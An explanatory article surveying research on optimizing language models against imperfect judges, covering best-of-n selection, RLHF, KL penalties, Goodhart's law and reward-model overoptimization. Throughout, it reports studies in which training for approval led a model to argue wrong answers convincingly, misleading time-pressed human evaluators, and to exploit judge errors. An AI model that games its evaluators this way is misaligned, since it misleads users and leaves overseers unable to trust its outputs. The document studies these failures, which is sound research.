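# Optimization against a judge and the production of convincing wrong answers

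## The generator, the judge and the advantage of checking over doing

Developers of language models often have no quick way to find out whether an answer is right, so they rely on a judge, either a person who reads the answer or a second model that scores it. Optimization against a judge means training a model, or choosing among its outputs, so that the judge approves more often. Companies train chatbots this way because a judge can often recognize a good answer that it could not have written. But judges sometimes approve wrong answers, so optimization can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct.

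### A story and a reader with three minutes

Evelyn E. Smith's story *The Blue Tower* (1958) is set on an Earth under the care of gentle beings called Belphins. Early on, the hero asks a Belphin where they come from, and it replies, "We come from beyond the stars." Near the end, he strikes a Belphin that is blocking his way, and it flies apart into springs and gears. The Belphins are robots, all run by a single alien shut in a tower because it cannot breathe Earth's air.

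Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had a language model answer a question about a story by choosing between "Robots" and "An alien race" and arguing for its choice. They gave the story, the answer and the argument to a person who had not read the story before and had three minutes to decide which option was correct.

The model picked the wrong answer, "An alien race". Its argument quoted the line about the stars and added that Belphins breathe a different air from humans. In fact, the Belphins in the streets breathe the same air as everyone else, which one character finds suspicious. The reader was still satisfied and wrote that the model "provides the evidence needed". Before it was trained to win approval, the model had given the same wrong answer with a worse argument, and the person judging it noticed that the quotation it relied on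 had little to do with the question.

The texts in the dataset this question comes from average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or a little under 4,000 words. Few people can read that much in three minutes. A reader can skim the text, or search it for a phrase to check a quotation, but the quotation about the stars would pass that check because it is genuine.

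In this case the model is the generator, the system that produces the outputs and is trained or selected to score highly. Papers often call it the policy. The reader is the judge, as is anything else that scores or accepts outputs, such as a reward model (a model trained on human or machine preferences to give an output a numerical score) or a language model instructed to grade. Ground truth is whether the output is correct, known from a check that the judge does not see.

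*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the dataset that the Belphin question comes from, established ground truth by majority vote among people who read the whole text with no time limit. When fresh readers answered a sample of the questions, their majority agreed with the official answer 93.5% of the time, so even this ground truth is only a very careful human judgment. Other people had 45 seconds for each question, and on about half of the questions most of them chose wrongly.

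### Two ways of being right and wrong

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. The Belphin reader's verdict is an example of a false positive.

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and a judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. The judge accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. It rejects the other 28 wrong answers, so it judges 82 of the 100 correctly. If nobody selected the answers or trained the generator to get this judge to accept them, that 82% is the judge's static accuracy.

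Now suppose the generator is still correct 60 times in 100, but it argues its wrong answers better, and the judge's false-positive rate rises to 70%. The judge accepts 54 correct answers and 28 wrong ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 66% to 82%, so a developer who watches only that figure sees a large improvement, even though the generator is correct no more often than before. The judge's accuracy has dropped to 66%.

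Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, puts this bookkeeping into a formula. With c for the share of outputs that are correct,

acceptance rate = c × (true-positive rate) + (1 − c) × (false-positive rate).

The judge–truth gap is the acceptance rate minus c, and in the example it widens from 6 points to 22. Acceptance can rise because c rises, which is what the developer wants, or because the false-positive rate rises, and the developer cannot tell which from the acceptance rate alone. Zhou studies the reference-free judge, which, like the reader with three minutes, is given the question and the answer but no correct solution to compare with.

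### Why anyone relies on a judge

The case for judges rests on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation," as Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, put it in the December 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike called this a very general property and gave several examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Most computer scientists also believe, though nobody has proved, that a large class of problems have solutions that are quick to check and slow to find. In a talk a few months later, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike added that confirming a software bug someone has pointed out is much less work than finding it.

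The usual explanation for why checking is easier than producing an answer is that producing one means searching a vast number of possibilities, while checking means looking at only one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker already has a generator of sorts, since they can propose candidates and test each in turn. The difficulty is the number of candidates they would have to test.

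Leike's most interesting example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By Leike's estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. This is good evidence that reviewers quickly pick up a consistent signal, but weaker evidence that the signal is quality, because the same paper can fool both committees. Leike limits the claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

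Checking is sometimes harder than doing. Signing one's name, for example, is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is one's signature. Leike also mentions nutritional supplements, which buyers cannot test without a laboratory. The market for them is often full of products that do not work as labeled.

The verification advantage is the margin by which judging an answer is more reliable than producing one, for a given judge and task. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) illustrates it with two questions to a language model: "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?" A model may do better on the second, but it can also do well on yes-or-no questions by guessing. If nine in ten proposed answers are correct, a judge that always agrees is right 90% of the time without checking any of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score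 of the best constant guess.

The advantage remains after that correction. When Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models, the models learned to verify a fact before they learned to produce it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, tested three models on their own solutions and found that each classified steps as right or wrong more reliably than it wrote correct steps.

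How much easier checking is than doing depends on which wrong answers the judge has to reject. As Davidson and colleagues note, a judge that is asked about France's capital can dismiss "Banana" far more easily than "London". Researchers usually measure the advantage on answers that nobody optimized against the judge, either a model's ordinary attempts or planted errors. Leike warned that adversarially constructed inputs "may be a lot harder to evaluate", though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to generate, a point that researchers still dispute. Meanwhile, it has become a working assumption of the field that checking is easier than doing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) lists best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards among the methods that depend on this assumption.

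### Two ways of applying pressure

Best-of-n is the simpler way to use a judge. The generator writes n answers to a question, the judge scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The generator does not change. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that even n = 4 significantly increased human preference for the answers of WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser.

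Reinforcement learning changes the generator, and it needs far more scores than people could supply by hand, so developers usually begin by building an automatic judge. In preference training, people see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A reward model then learns to score answers so that a larger gap between two scores means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then optimize the generator against the reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the reward model and have a language model grade the answers. Others train the generator directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

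In each round of training, the generator samples a batch of answers, say eight to the Belphin question, some for robots and some for aliens, with various arguments. The judge scores each one. An optimizer then adjusts the generator's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. The slightly altered generator writes the next batch, and the process repeats, typically thousands of times over many different questions.

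Correctness affects this loop only through the score. If a smooth argument for aliens scores 0.9 and a clumsy argument for robots scores 0.6, the update makes the generator more likely to produce the argument for aliens. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the generator having any concept of deception.

Researchers measure how much pressure a judge has exerted by how far the generator has moved from where it started, and the standard measure is KL divergence. For each answer from the optimized generator, they calculate how many times more probable it is under that generator than under the original, then take the natural logarithm. The average over many answers is the KL divergence, in units called nats. An unchanged generator scores zero. At 10 nats, a typical answer is about 22,000 times as probable as it was before. People often call KL divergence a distance, though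 Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, concedes that the word is not strictly right, since measuring from the new generator to the old gives a different number than measuring from the old to the new.

The measure also applies to best-of-n, because picking the best of n draws changes which answers come out. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching about 0.6 nats for best-of-4 and 3.2 for best-of-64. OpenAI reached around 10 nats with reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization, and calculated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per question to match that. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce answers that the original generator would almost never have written. Developers normally limit this drift. In the procedure Lambert describes in *Lecture 10*, the optimizer maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

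### Correctness, approval and reward

So far "the judge" has meant both the person whose approval developers want and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. Wen and colleagues distinguish these from each other and from correctness. In their programming task, the generator writes a Python program to solve a problem. The program is correct if it passes all the dataset's unit tests for that problem, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right one. There are 34 tests per problem on average. The program has human approval if a student with Python experience, given ten minutes, thinks it is correct. In a pilot study, the students relied heavily on their own tests, using an average of 2.4 simple ones per program. To approximate this, the training reward is given to programs that pass the two simplest tests in the dataset.

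The reward imitated human judgment rather well. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Correctness correlated less closely with people's verdicts, at 0.49. The reward's imitation included people's habit of testing too little.

Developers have a fair chance of noticing when a model earns high training reward for outputs that people would not approve of. Wen and colleagues cite a summarization model that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure, with summaries that were barely readable. Anyone who read a few would have noticed the problem. Spot-checking does not help much when people approve of outputs that are wrong, because the developer doing it is also a human judge and is usually in a hurry.

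Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is the judge's verdict. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a judge which is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances once the generator adapts to the judge's past verdicts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect that training a model for human approval will concentrate its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. A judge that accepts 30% of the wrong answers a generator happens to produce may therefore accept a larger share when the answers are chosen to win its approval.

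## Why a judge's accuracy on ordinary samples does not survive selection

A judge's false-positive rate depends on which wrong answers it is given. Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, of which 30 are correct. Of the 70 wrong answers, 63 contain a mistake that the judge detects and 7 contain one that it misses. The judge accepts those 7, so its false-positive rate is 10%. If it also accepts 27 of the 30 correct answers, its true-positive rate is 90%, and it judges 90 of the 100 answers correctly. Of the 34 answers it accepts, 27 (79%) are correct.

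Now suppose that optimization against this judge changes only the mix of wrong answers, so that the judge rejects 28 and accepts 42. The generator is still correct 30 times in 100, and the judge would give any particular answer the same verdict as before. But the judge's false-positive rate is now 60% and its accuracy is 55%. Of the 69 answers it accepts, only 27 (39%) are correct.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem for reward models. A reward model that fits the answers in its training data well may still misjudge the different answers that the optimized generator writes.

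### How large the gap can get

The judge–truth gap in this example grows from 4 points to 39. Zhou derives a limit on it. It follows from the formula for the acceptance rate. Subtract c, the share of outputs that are correct, and replace the true-positive rate with one minus the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects. This leaves

gap = (1 − c) × (false-positive rate) − c × (false-negative rate).

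In the example, the gap is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39. Since the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1 and the second term only reduces the gap, the gap is at most 1 − c, where c is the generator's accuracy. The limit is 70 points for a generator that is correct 30% of the time and 5 points for one that is correct 95% of the time.

This bound, which Zhou calls falsifiable, is simple algebra and cannot fail if c comes from the same outputs as the acceptance rate. The empirical claim is that a developer can instead use the generator's accuracy from before training as c, which works as long as training doesn't lower that accuracy. In Zhou's experiments accuracy stayed roughly level, and in the most exposed setting the gap reached 0.735, below the bound of 0.791.

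A judge can be unreliable even when the gap between its acceptance rate and the generator's accuracy is small. If a generator is correct half the time, and the judge rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the errors cancel and the gap is zero, but a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong.

Optimization can also make the generator less correct while acceptance rises. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens for a fixed judge that never rejects a correct answer. Let p be the acceptance rate and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that the generator is correct p × (1 − q) of the time. Over a short stretch of training, correctness falls if

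p × (increase in q) > (1 − q) × (increase in p).

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the judge accepts more answers. If acceptance rises from 50% to 55% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 30%, correctness falls from 40% to 38.5%.

Training raises q by reinforcing accepted wrong answers in proportion to their share, so this effect strengthens as they become more common. What the generator learns from imitating correct answers and avoiding rejected ones also affects q. This learning raises q further if it helps convincing wrong answers more than correct ones, but if it helps correct answers more, it can outweigh the first effect and keep q from growing.

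### Trying until the judge says yes

Even if a judge's error rates stay the same on every question, its approvals can become less reliable when the generator keeps trying. A common way to use a judge that only accepts or rejects is to draw answers until it accepts one. On a single question, an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct if it was the hundredth drawn than if it was the first. With the rates at the start of this section, more attempts therefore cannot raise the chance that the accepted answer is correct above 79%.

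The judge's approvals become less reliable when the generator can retry each question until an answer is accepted. Suppose the generator answers correctly 80% of the time on half the questions and 5% of the time on the other, harder half. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones on both halves. With one attempt per question, 87% of accepted answers are correct, mostly because the judge rejects most answers to the hard questions. With unlimited attempts, every question ends with an accepted answer, but only 65% of these are correct. Per 100 questions, the user gets 65 correct answers instead of 38, but also 35 approved wrong answers instead of 6.

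Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. For two sets of short coding problems, they used the original unit tests as the judge and a much larger hidden set of tests as ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. Some of this difference would appear even if the false-positive rate were constant, because weaker models write fewer correct programs to begin with. Whatever the cause, some models could not match a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, however many attempts they had.

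Stroebl and colleagues also applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was then often below 10, even when computation carried no penalty. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

### One bad answer in a hundred

Best-of-n is harder on a judge than this because it selects the output with the highest score, not just one with a passing score. Suppose a judge ranks outputs correctly, except that 1% of them are wrong answers that it scores above everything else. It would misorder at most 2% of randomly chosen pairs, which is excellent by the usual standards.

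Best-of-n returns the bad answer if it appears at least once among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it returns a correct answer if one was drawn. For a generator that is correct 30% of the time, best-of-n returns a correct answer with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ.

| Number of draws (n) | Returns the overrated wrong answer | Returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% |
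| 4 | 4% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | 88% |
| 30 | 26% | 74% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 300 | 95% | 5% |

The judge is very useful up to about ten draws. After that, nearly every set of draws already contains a correct answer, so further draws mostly raise the chance of including a wrong answer that the judge scores above the correct ones. By 120 draws, the user does no better than with a single unselected answer, even though the judge's score for the chosen answer never falls as draws are added.

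The judge's average accuracy does not show this because it counts every error equally, regardless of where it falls in the ranking. Suppose another judge also misplaces one output in a hundred, but errs by scoring a correct answer below everything else. Its average accuracy is about the same, yet best-of-300 selection with this judge almost never picks a wrong answer, since some other correct answer will score highest. Ordinary samples also include very little information about the top of the ranking. Someone who checks 50 random outputs has a 61% chance of never seeing the bad answer that the first judge overrates.

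### Which kinds of error cause a decline

A judge can also make many errors and still be safe to optimize against. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure fails under optimization: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional effect is the mildest and the only unavoidable one. If a score is true quality plus random noise, the top-scoring answer is usually both good and lucky, so it is worse than its score suggests.

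Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula. Let X be the true quality of an answer and Z the noise, independent of each other and both normally distributed, and let the score be their sum. Then

expected quality at score s = mean(X) + (s − mean(X) − mean(Z)) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If quality has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, and an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1.6 points better. The fraction is positive and the same at every score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Optimization therefore raises expected quality more slowly than it would with a perfect judge, but never lowers it. With this judge, picking the best of 100 answers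 gives 89% of the improvement that a perfect judge would, and the percentage is the same for the best of 10,000.

This noisy judge puts two random answers in the right order only 85% of the time, compared with at least 98% for the judge in the table. Yet a developer could optimize against the noisy judge indefinitely without harm, while optimizing against the more accurate one becomes harmful after about a hundred draws.

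The formula depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of quality and error with other distributions. In one case, the error follows a power law, so huge errors are rare but not extremely rare, and its tail is thicker than that of quality. Among the highest-scoring outputs, a higher score then goes with lower quality.

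Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result about outputs that score above some threshold. If the judge's error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, the expected quality of these outputs falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. This happens because huge errors are then much more common than superb answers, so nearly all very high scores belong to ordinary answers that the judge has badly overrated.

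If the judge's error is independent of quality, a better answer is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so the selected answers are on average no worse than unselected ones. In the table, by contrast, selection lowers the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 5%. That can happen only if the judge's large errors fall mainly on wrong answers. This is almost automatic when the judge is grading correctness, because a correct answer already deserves the top grade and only a wrong one can be overrated.

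Gao and colleagues attribute the declines they measured mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs into a region where the pattern the judge learned no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model would learn to favor length. The generator would then write answers longer than any in the data, where extra length adds nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to using a wind gauge in winds stronger than it was built for, where its readings may be systematically too low.

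Causal Goodhart can happen at ordinary lengths. Longer answers may have been better only because writers with more to say wrote more. If so, a generator that pads its answers makes them longer without adding content, and length no longer predicts quality.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. The standard illustration is a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A generator would produce this effect only by actively manipulating the judge. Gao and colleagues did not think their 2022 models could do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

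*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examined how well a judge's accuracy predicts the outcome of optimizing against it. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the human preferences in the training data for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold judge, the stand-in for ground truth, and optimized generators against the other nine. More accurate reward models tended to lead to better results by the gold judge's standard, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

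But reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different results. If the only problem were normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine how much quality optimization loses, but some of the pairs fell well off the predicted curve. As optimization increased, quality hardly fell with one gold judge but fell for nearly every reward model with another. Even randomly reversing preferences in the training data, which is about the most noise-like damage possible, produced declines that noise alone can't explain.

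### What a low average error guarantees

The judge with one bad answer in a hundred may seem contrived. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a developer who knows only a judge's average error cannot rule such cases out. They fix a question and compare the judge's score for each answer with its true quality, both on a scale that can run from 0 to 1. The judge's average error is ε, where ε² is the average squared difference between the two over the generator's ordinary answers. The loss is how far the chosen answer falls short, in expected true quality, of some better way of answering the question. Leaving out constants, the loss under best-of-n is at most

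C × log(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²).

C measures coverage. It is small when good answers are common in the generator's ordinary output and large when they are rare. The first term is the loss from not yet having drawn a good answer, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from choosing a bad answer that the judge rates highly, which grows with n.

The second term follows from the fact that best-of-n cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it was before. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected answers is therefore at most √n times ε. The judge in the table is off by about 1 on 1% of answers, so ε² is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. The limit is 0.2 for best-of-4 and 1 for best-of-100. Because 1 is the whole length of the scale, the limit for best-of-100 guarantees nothing.

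Huang and colleagues also show that this loss can actually occur. For any ε up to 0.25 and any n that is not too small, some combination of generator, judge and true quality makes best-of-n lose about √(n × ε²), up to logarithmic factors, even though good answers are easy to find. This is the worst case, and an actual judge may do much better. But to know whether it does, the developer would need to know something about where the judge's errors lie, which can't be learned from its average error.

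A better selection method can reduce the loss, but only up to a point. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss of best-of-n shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, which is slower than ε itself. For every method, there are cases where the loss is at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). If the generator writes the ideal answer once in 400 attempts, C is 400, and with a judge whose average error is 0.1, the loss can be half the scale whatever selection method the developer uses. A judge's average error therefore gives the weakest guarantee on hard questions, where good answers are rare.

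### What a penalty changes

The usual penalty on KL divergence can limit the damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why with a small example. Three possible outputs have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that is very strong in the third output, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

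Suppose the generator initially writes the three outputs 50%, 49% and 1% of the time, so their average acceptability is 0.75. With a well-chosen KL penalty, it shifts probability from the second output to the first, and the average rises to about 0.88. The third output has the highest reward, but only by 0.02, which is too little to outweigh the penalty for making a rare output common. If the developer removes the penalty, the generator writes only the third output and the average falls to 0.4.

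This protection fails if the judge sometimes gives absurdly high scores. Suppose one answer in a million scores 10,000. A generator that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 100, yet its KL divergence from the original is only 0.08 nats, less than that of best-of-2. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the scores have a heavy tail, some generator gets an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence. If the tail comes from the judge's errors, that generator may be no better than the original. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

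Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear sign of them. In their most realistic test, the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token strings that one of the models would score very highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The extreme failure seems unlikely for these two reward models. But the reassuring half of the theory is in doubt, because it requires errors that are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that this does not seem to hold in practice.

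Huang and colleagues propose a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which depends on how many times more likely each answer has become rather than on the logarithm of that number. It therefore penalizes more heavily any change that makes a very rare answer common. Their method draws n answers and picks one at random, with a capped preference for high scores. For a fixed penalty, its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, and with the right penalty, the guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor. Choosing that penalty requires knowing ε and C, which a developer may not know.

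Neither kind of penalty contains information about which accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts both answer A and answer B, and only one of them is correct. The training record contains the same prompts, answers, verdicts and updates whichever one it is. A rule that uses this record to make B rarer and keep A helps if B is wrong, but if A is wrong, it makes the correct answer rarer. Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no monitor can detect from the training record alone whether a judge is accepting wrong answers. They also prove that no automatic correction based on the record, including a penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

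The guarantee in the proof must hold for every possible truth that fits the judge's verdicts, however implausible. A developer who already knows that certain answers are bad, such as programs that contain the expected test results and compute nothing, can use that information from outside the record. Moya and colleagues get such information from audits, which show whether some of the accepted answers are correct.

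### When ordinary accuracy carries over

All of this requires wrong answers that the judge accepts and a generator that can produce them. A proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof by computer, accepts no invalid proofs under any amount of pressure, so its false-positive rate stays at zero and the gap cannot be positive. It may fail to accept some valid proofs, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that the remedy is to try again. The user still has to make sure the formal statement is the one they wanted proved.

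Sometimes there are wrong answers that the judge would accept, but the generator almost never produces them. If the bad answer in the table turned up once in a million draws, best-of-100 would return it on about one question in 10,000. Light selection is fairly safe for the same reason. Best-of-4 can at most double the judge's average error, wherever the errors are. This protection depends on both the generator and the optimization method, though, and reinforcement learning can remove it.

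Restricting the choice to a few options can also help. Skalse and colleagues call a judge's score unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the score while lowering true quality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two of their theorems. When the policies vary continuously, as in gradient training, a score is unhackable only if it rates every policy the same, which makes it useless, or ranks the policies exactly as true quality does. For a finite set of policies, under a mild condition, there is always a useful but imperfect score that is unhackable. A developer who uses a judge to choose among five finished models has a finite set, but the theorem doesn't show that the developer's own judge is unhackable.

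A generator that is nearly always correct produces few wrong answers for a judge to accept. If its accuracy is c, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed that accuracy by at most 1 − c. On a set of factual questions where Zhou's generator was right 89% of the time, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct, even after the generator had trained against it. But the limit applies to each group of questions separately. A generator that is correct on 95% of all questions may be correct on only 20% of the hardest ones, where the acceptance rate can still exceed accuracy by as much as 80 points.

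## How true quality changes as optimization increases

Optimizing against an imperfect judge often improves true quality at first and reduces it later, so a developer needs to know when to stop. Finding that point requires measuring quality at many levels of optimization, which would take a large number of human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization therefore used a synthetic setup, in which a reward model replaced the human raters.

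In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran an experiment whose design later studies followed. Their gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. It scored 100,000 pairs of answers from a generator and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized generators against each proxy and tracked the gold judge's score, scaled so that the original generator averaged 0 and gold scores had a standard deviation of 1.

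One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold judge. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, and it scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold judge. Scores on individual questions were erratic, but averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of answers increased, while the proxy's score kept rising.

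### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized generator and the original. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the generator's possible answers that score below a given answer. For an ordinary answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, a value u is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio among winning answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

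Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper limit on the divergence. If a generator has just two equally likely answers, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the generator is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n draws, which is usually the case for long answers but not for multiple-choice ones.

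Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In the first curve, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that gain disappears. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues chose these forms because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n curve, which they chose using n up to 1,000, then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong for very light optimization, since its slope at zero is infinite.

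The peak for best-of-n follows from setting the slope, α − 2βd, to zero. This gives d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Number of draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
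| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

With these values, a developer who overshoots the optimum of 148 answers and draws 1,000 loses only 5% of the gain. Drawing 16 answers provides 90% of the gain.

Reinforcement learning is easier to overdo. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under the fitted curve, training for twice as many steps as it takes to reach the peak loses 39% of the maximum gain, and training for 2.7 times as many loses all of it, whatever the values of α and β.

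### What moves the peak

β fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so optimization against larger proxies could go further before the gold score declined. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

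A more capable generator does not necessarily find a proxy's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues compared generators of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores.

In a study of creative writing, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*) found that generator size mattered more. They trained generators of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a 4-billion-parameter language-model judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. The largest generator reached the highest gold rating, but it peaked around step 130 of 460 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter generator peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end. This doesn't directly contradict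 the earlier result, because a larger generator may move further in each step. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger generators simply did better.

The reasoning judges also agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that gave only a verdict trained generators to a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. A developer who chose the judge that was more accurate on the fixed set would usually have chosen the worse one for training.

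### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a deliberately simple model. Each possible answer has a true quality, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move the generator by at most K nats. The gain in average quality is then at most

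σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof establishes two separate limits, and the smaller one applies. The limit from K starts with a standard inequality. For any positive number t, t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^(t × (quality − μ)) under the original generator. The original generator picks answers without knowing their quality, so with normally distributed quality that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

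gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t, √(2K)/σ, turns the right side into σ√(2K).

The limit from M would hold even if the developer could move the generator any distance. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer learns nothing from them about the rest, whose expected quality stays at μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, and the developer can do no better than always pick the best of them. The expected maximum of m normal values is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The 1 inside the logarithm accounts for prompts where none of the compared answers is worth choosing.

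Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. Then pM is 300 and its logarithm is 5.7, which corresponds to best-of-n with about 800 draws. Doubling the data would justify raising K by only 0.7 nats. To double the achievable gain, the developer would have to raise pM to about 300⁴, or 8 billion. Since a developer cannot easily measure p, the rule is more useful for adjusting K as the data grow than for choosing its initial value.

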